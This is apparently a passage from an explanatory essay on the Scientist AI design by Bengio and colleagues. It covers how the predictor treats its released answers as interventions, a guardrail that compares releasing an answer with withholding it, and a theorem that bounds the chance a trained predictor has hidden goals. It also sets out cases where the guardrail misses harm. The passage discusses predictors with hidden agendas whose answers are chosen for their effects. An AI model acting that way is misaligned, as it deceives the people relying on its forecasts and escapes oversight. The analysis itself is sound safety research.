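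- Level 2 adds statements about the probabilities released for level 1 statements, and so on without end.

At each level, the new statements refer only to answers about earlier levels, so the definition never becomes circular. An extra digit shows whether the system withheld its answer. Each of these variables is also indexed by n, the number of records in the training data. In a causal model, an answer can't influence the n records that produced it, but it may influence later records, which can enter the next training run.

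The predictor treats a released answer as an *intervention*, written do(Q̃ = q), where Q̃ is the released answer and q is its value. Suppose the system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Ordinarily, this would be evidence that the system had seen something alarming in the bank's accounts. An intervention instead sets the published figure to 90% regardless of the bank's accounts, so it can change the predictor's probability that depositors will panic, but not its probabilities about what the accounts contain.

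Before releasing an answer, the scaffold looks for a value that remains correct once people have seen it:

q = Q(the bank fails, given do(Q̃ = q))

In the earlier example of depositors who panic when the forecast is above 50%, both 90% and 5% satisfy this equation. Nothing in the reflective universal inductor favored one over the other. Here the scaffold has to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to choose the answer with less predicted harm, which is 5%.

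Sometimes no answer is consistent with the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the published probability of its failure is above 50%, and the bank fails 10% of the time with a rescue and 80% of the time without one. Any forecast above 50% is too high, and any forecast of 50% or below is too low. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the value with the smallest mismatch, which here is 50%, although the true chance would then be 80%. Withholding the answer may be better.

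### Is the predictor still blind to itself?

The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI instead suggested asking about an imaginary world where the AI's output has no effect, and leaving the AI out of the question wherever possible. A critic objected that a predictor that ignores itself will give wrong answers, because people want predictions so that they can act on them, and those actions change the world. The imaginary world also differs from the real one because the AI's chips, electricity and staff would all be doing something else. The critic later wrote that the anvil problem is a sharper example of this failure, and expected wrong answers well beyond such narrow cases.

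In principle, the new variables largely answer the part of the objection about published forecasts. LawZero describes the effects of an answer as "simply more causal chains" for the predictor to model. But the formal language doesn't yet include the do(Q̃ = q) statements, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. The predictor also has to learn what its answers do, and since none of its training records can be an effect of those answers, it would have to generalise from human forecasts and from toy examples that the designers add to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such hypothetical questions an open problem.

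The part about hardware is less settled. The ordinary statements at level 0 can describe the predictor's computer, including its temperature and any anvil above it. But the special variables represent only the answers the system releases, not the computation that produces them. In the earlier server room example, a long calculation heats the room to 41°C whatever answer comes out. The guardrail wouldn't detect any harm from that heat, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and Q has already done the calculation in both cases.

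The predictor also has to forecast some of its own behaviour. When the guardrail estimates harm, it fixes the predictor's answer to the current question by intervention but leaves the rule for answering all other questions unchanged. If the harm depends on what the system tells people next month, the predictor has to estimate its own later answers. It can't fully simulate itself for every possible question, so these estimates will involve logical uncertainty too.

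### A guarantee relative to P_n

The paper's main theorem is about a predictor that develops hidden goals. The designers choose a harmful event and a limit. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than the limit, compared with never answering anything. At every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

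R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss. C limits how much training can increase that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. They present this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

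Approximation errors may be far from independent, though. Suppose trained predictors represent "flattery harms vulnerable users" as a single hidden fact, and 1% of them miss it. Those predictors could misjudge all 10,000 replies together, so about 1% of trained predictors would be dangerous. If R were 10^-20,000, C would have to be at least 10^19,998. The theorem would still be true, but its bound would be at least 1%. This failure doesn't require a hidden goal, and the design encourages each predictor to use one representation for many questions. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. That argument is stronger against hidden goals than against a shared omission.

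The definition of danger also uses P_n to measure the probability of harm. If the class lacks the theory of the tank's flaw, P_n gives a one in a million chance of a burst at both 10 and 15 bar. Suppose the operators would fill the tank to 10 bar without an answer, but a reassuring forecast persuades them to fill it to 15. The tank bursts, yet a predictor that matched P_n exactly counts as safe, because under P_n its answer didn't increase the risk.

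Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover hazards that P_n misses. They also exclude deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

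Even relative to P_n, the argument needs the further assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 nats and the increases add up, the total increase is 10 nats, which turns a one in a million chance into about 2%.

These exclusions affect what "honest" means. For Bengio and colleagues, an honest predictor is calibrated and doesn't choose its answers for their effects, but it can still be mistaken. Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, although it may withhold knowledge. If Q is accurate, its high confidence is usually good evidence that P_n is also confident. Whether people should trust P_n depends on the prior,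 the data and the hypothesis class.

*Honesty and Its Limits*, a philosophical response from November 2026, discusses a related distinction from Evans and colleagues (2021). An AI is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. They preferred truthfulness as a goal, partly because an honest AI could still state falsehoods through negligence. *Honesty and Its Limits* replies that this problem comes from an overly simple definition of honesty, and that honesty is still desirable, though training for it raises its own difficulties. In the terms used here, a truthful predictor would have to track P*, while the Scientist AI aims at P_n.

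*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the predictor as one component of a larger system. It proposes adding independent verification and operational controls, so that an action such as installing a software patch doesn't depend on the predictor's estimate alone. This could help with errors in P_n as well as in Q, provided the other checks don't fail in the same cases as the predictor. A second predictor with the same hypothesis class would probably approve the fill to 15 bar too, but a relief valve set to open at 11 bar would protect the tank whatever either predictor estimated.
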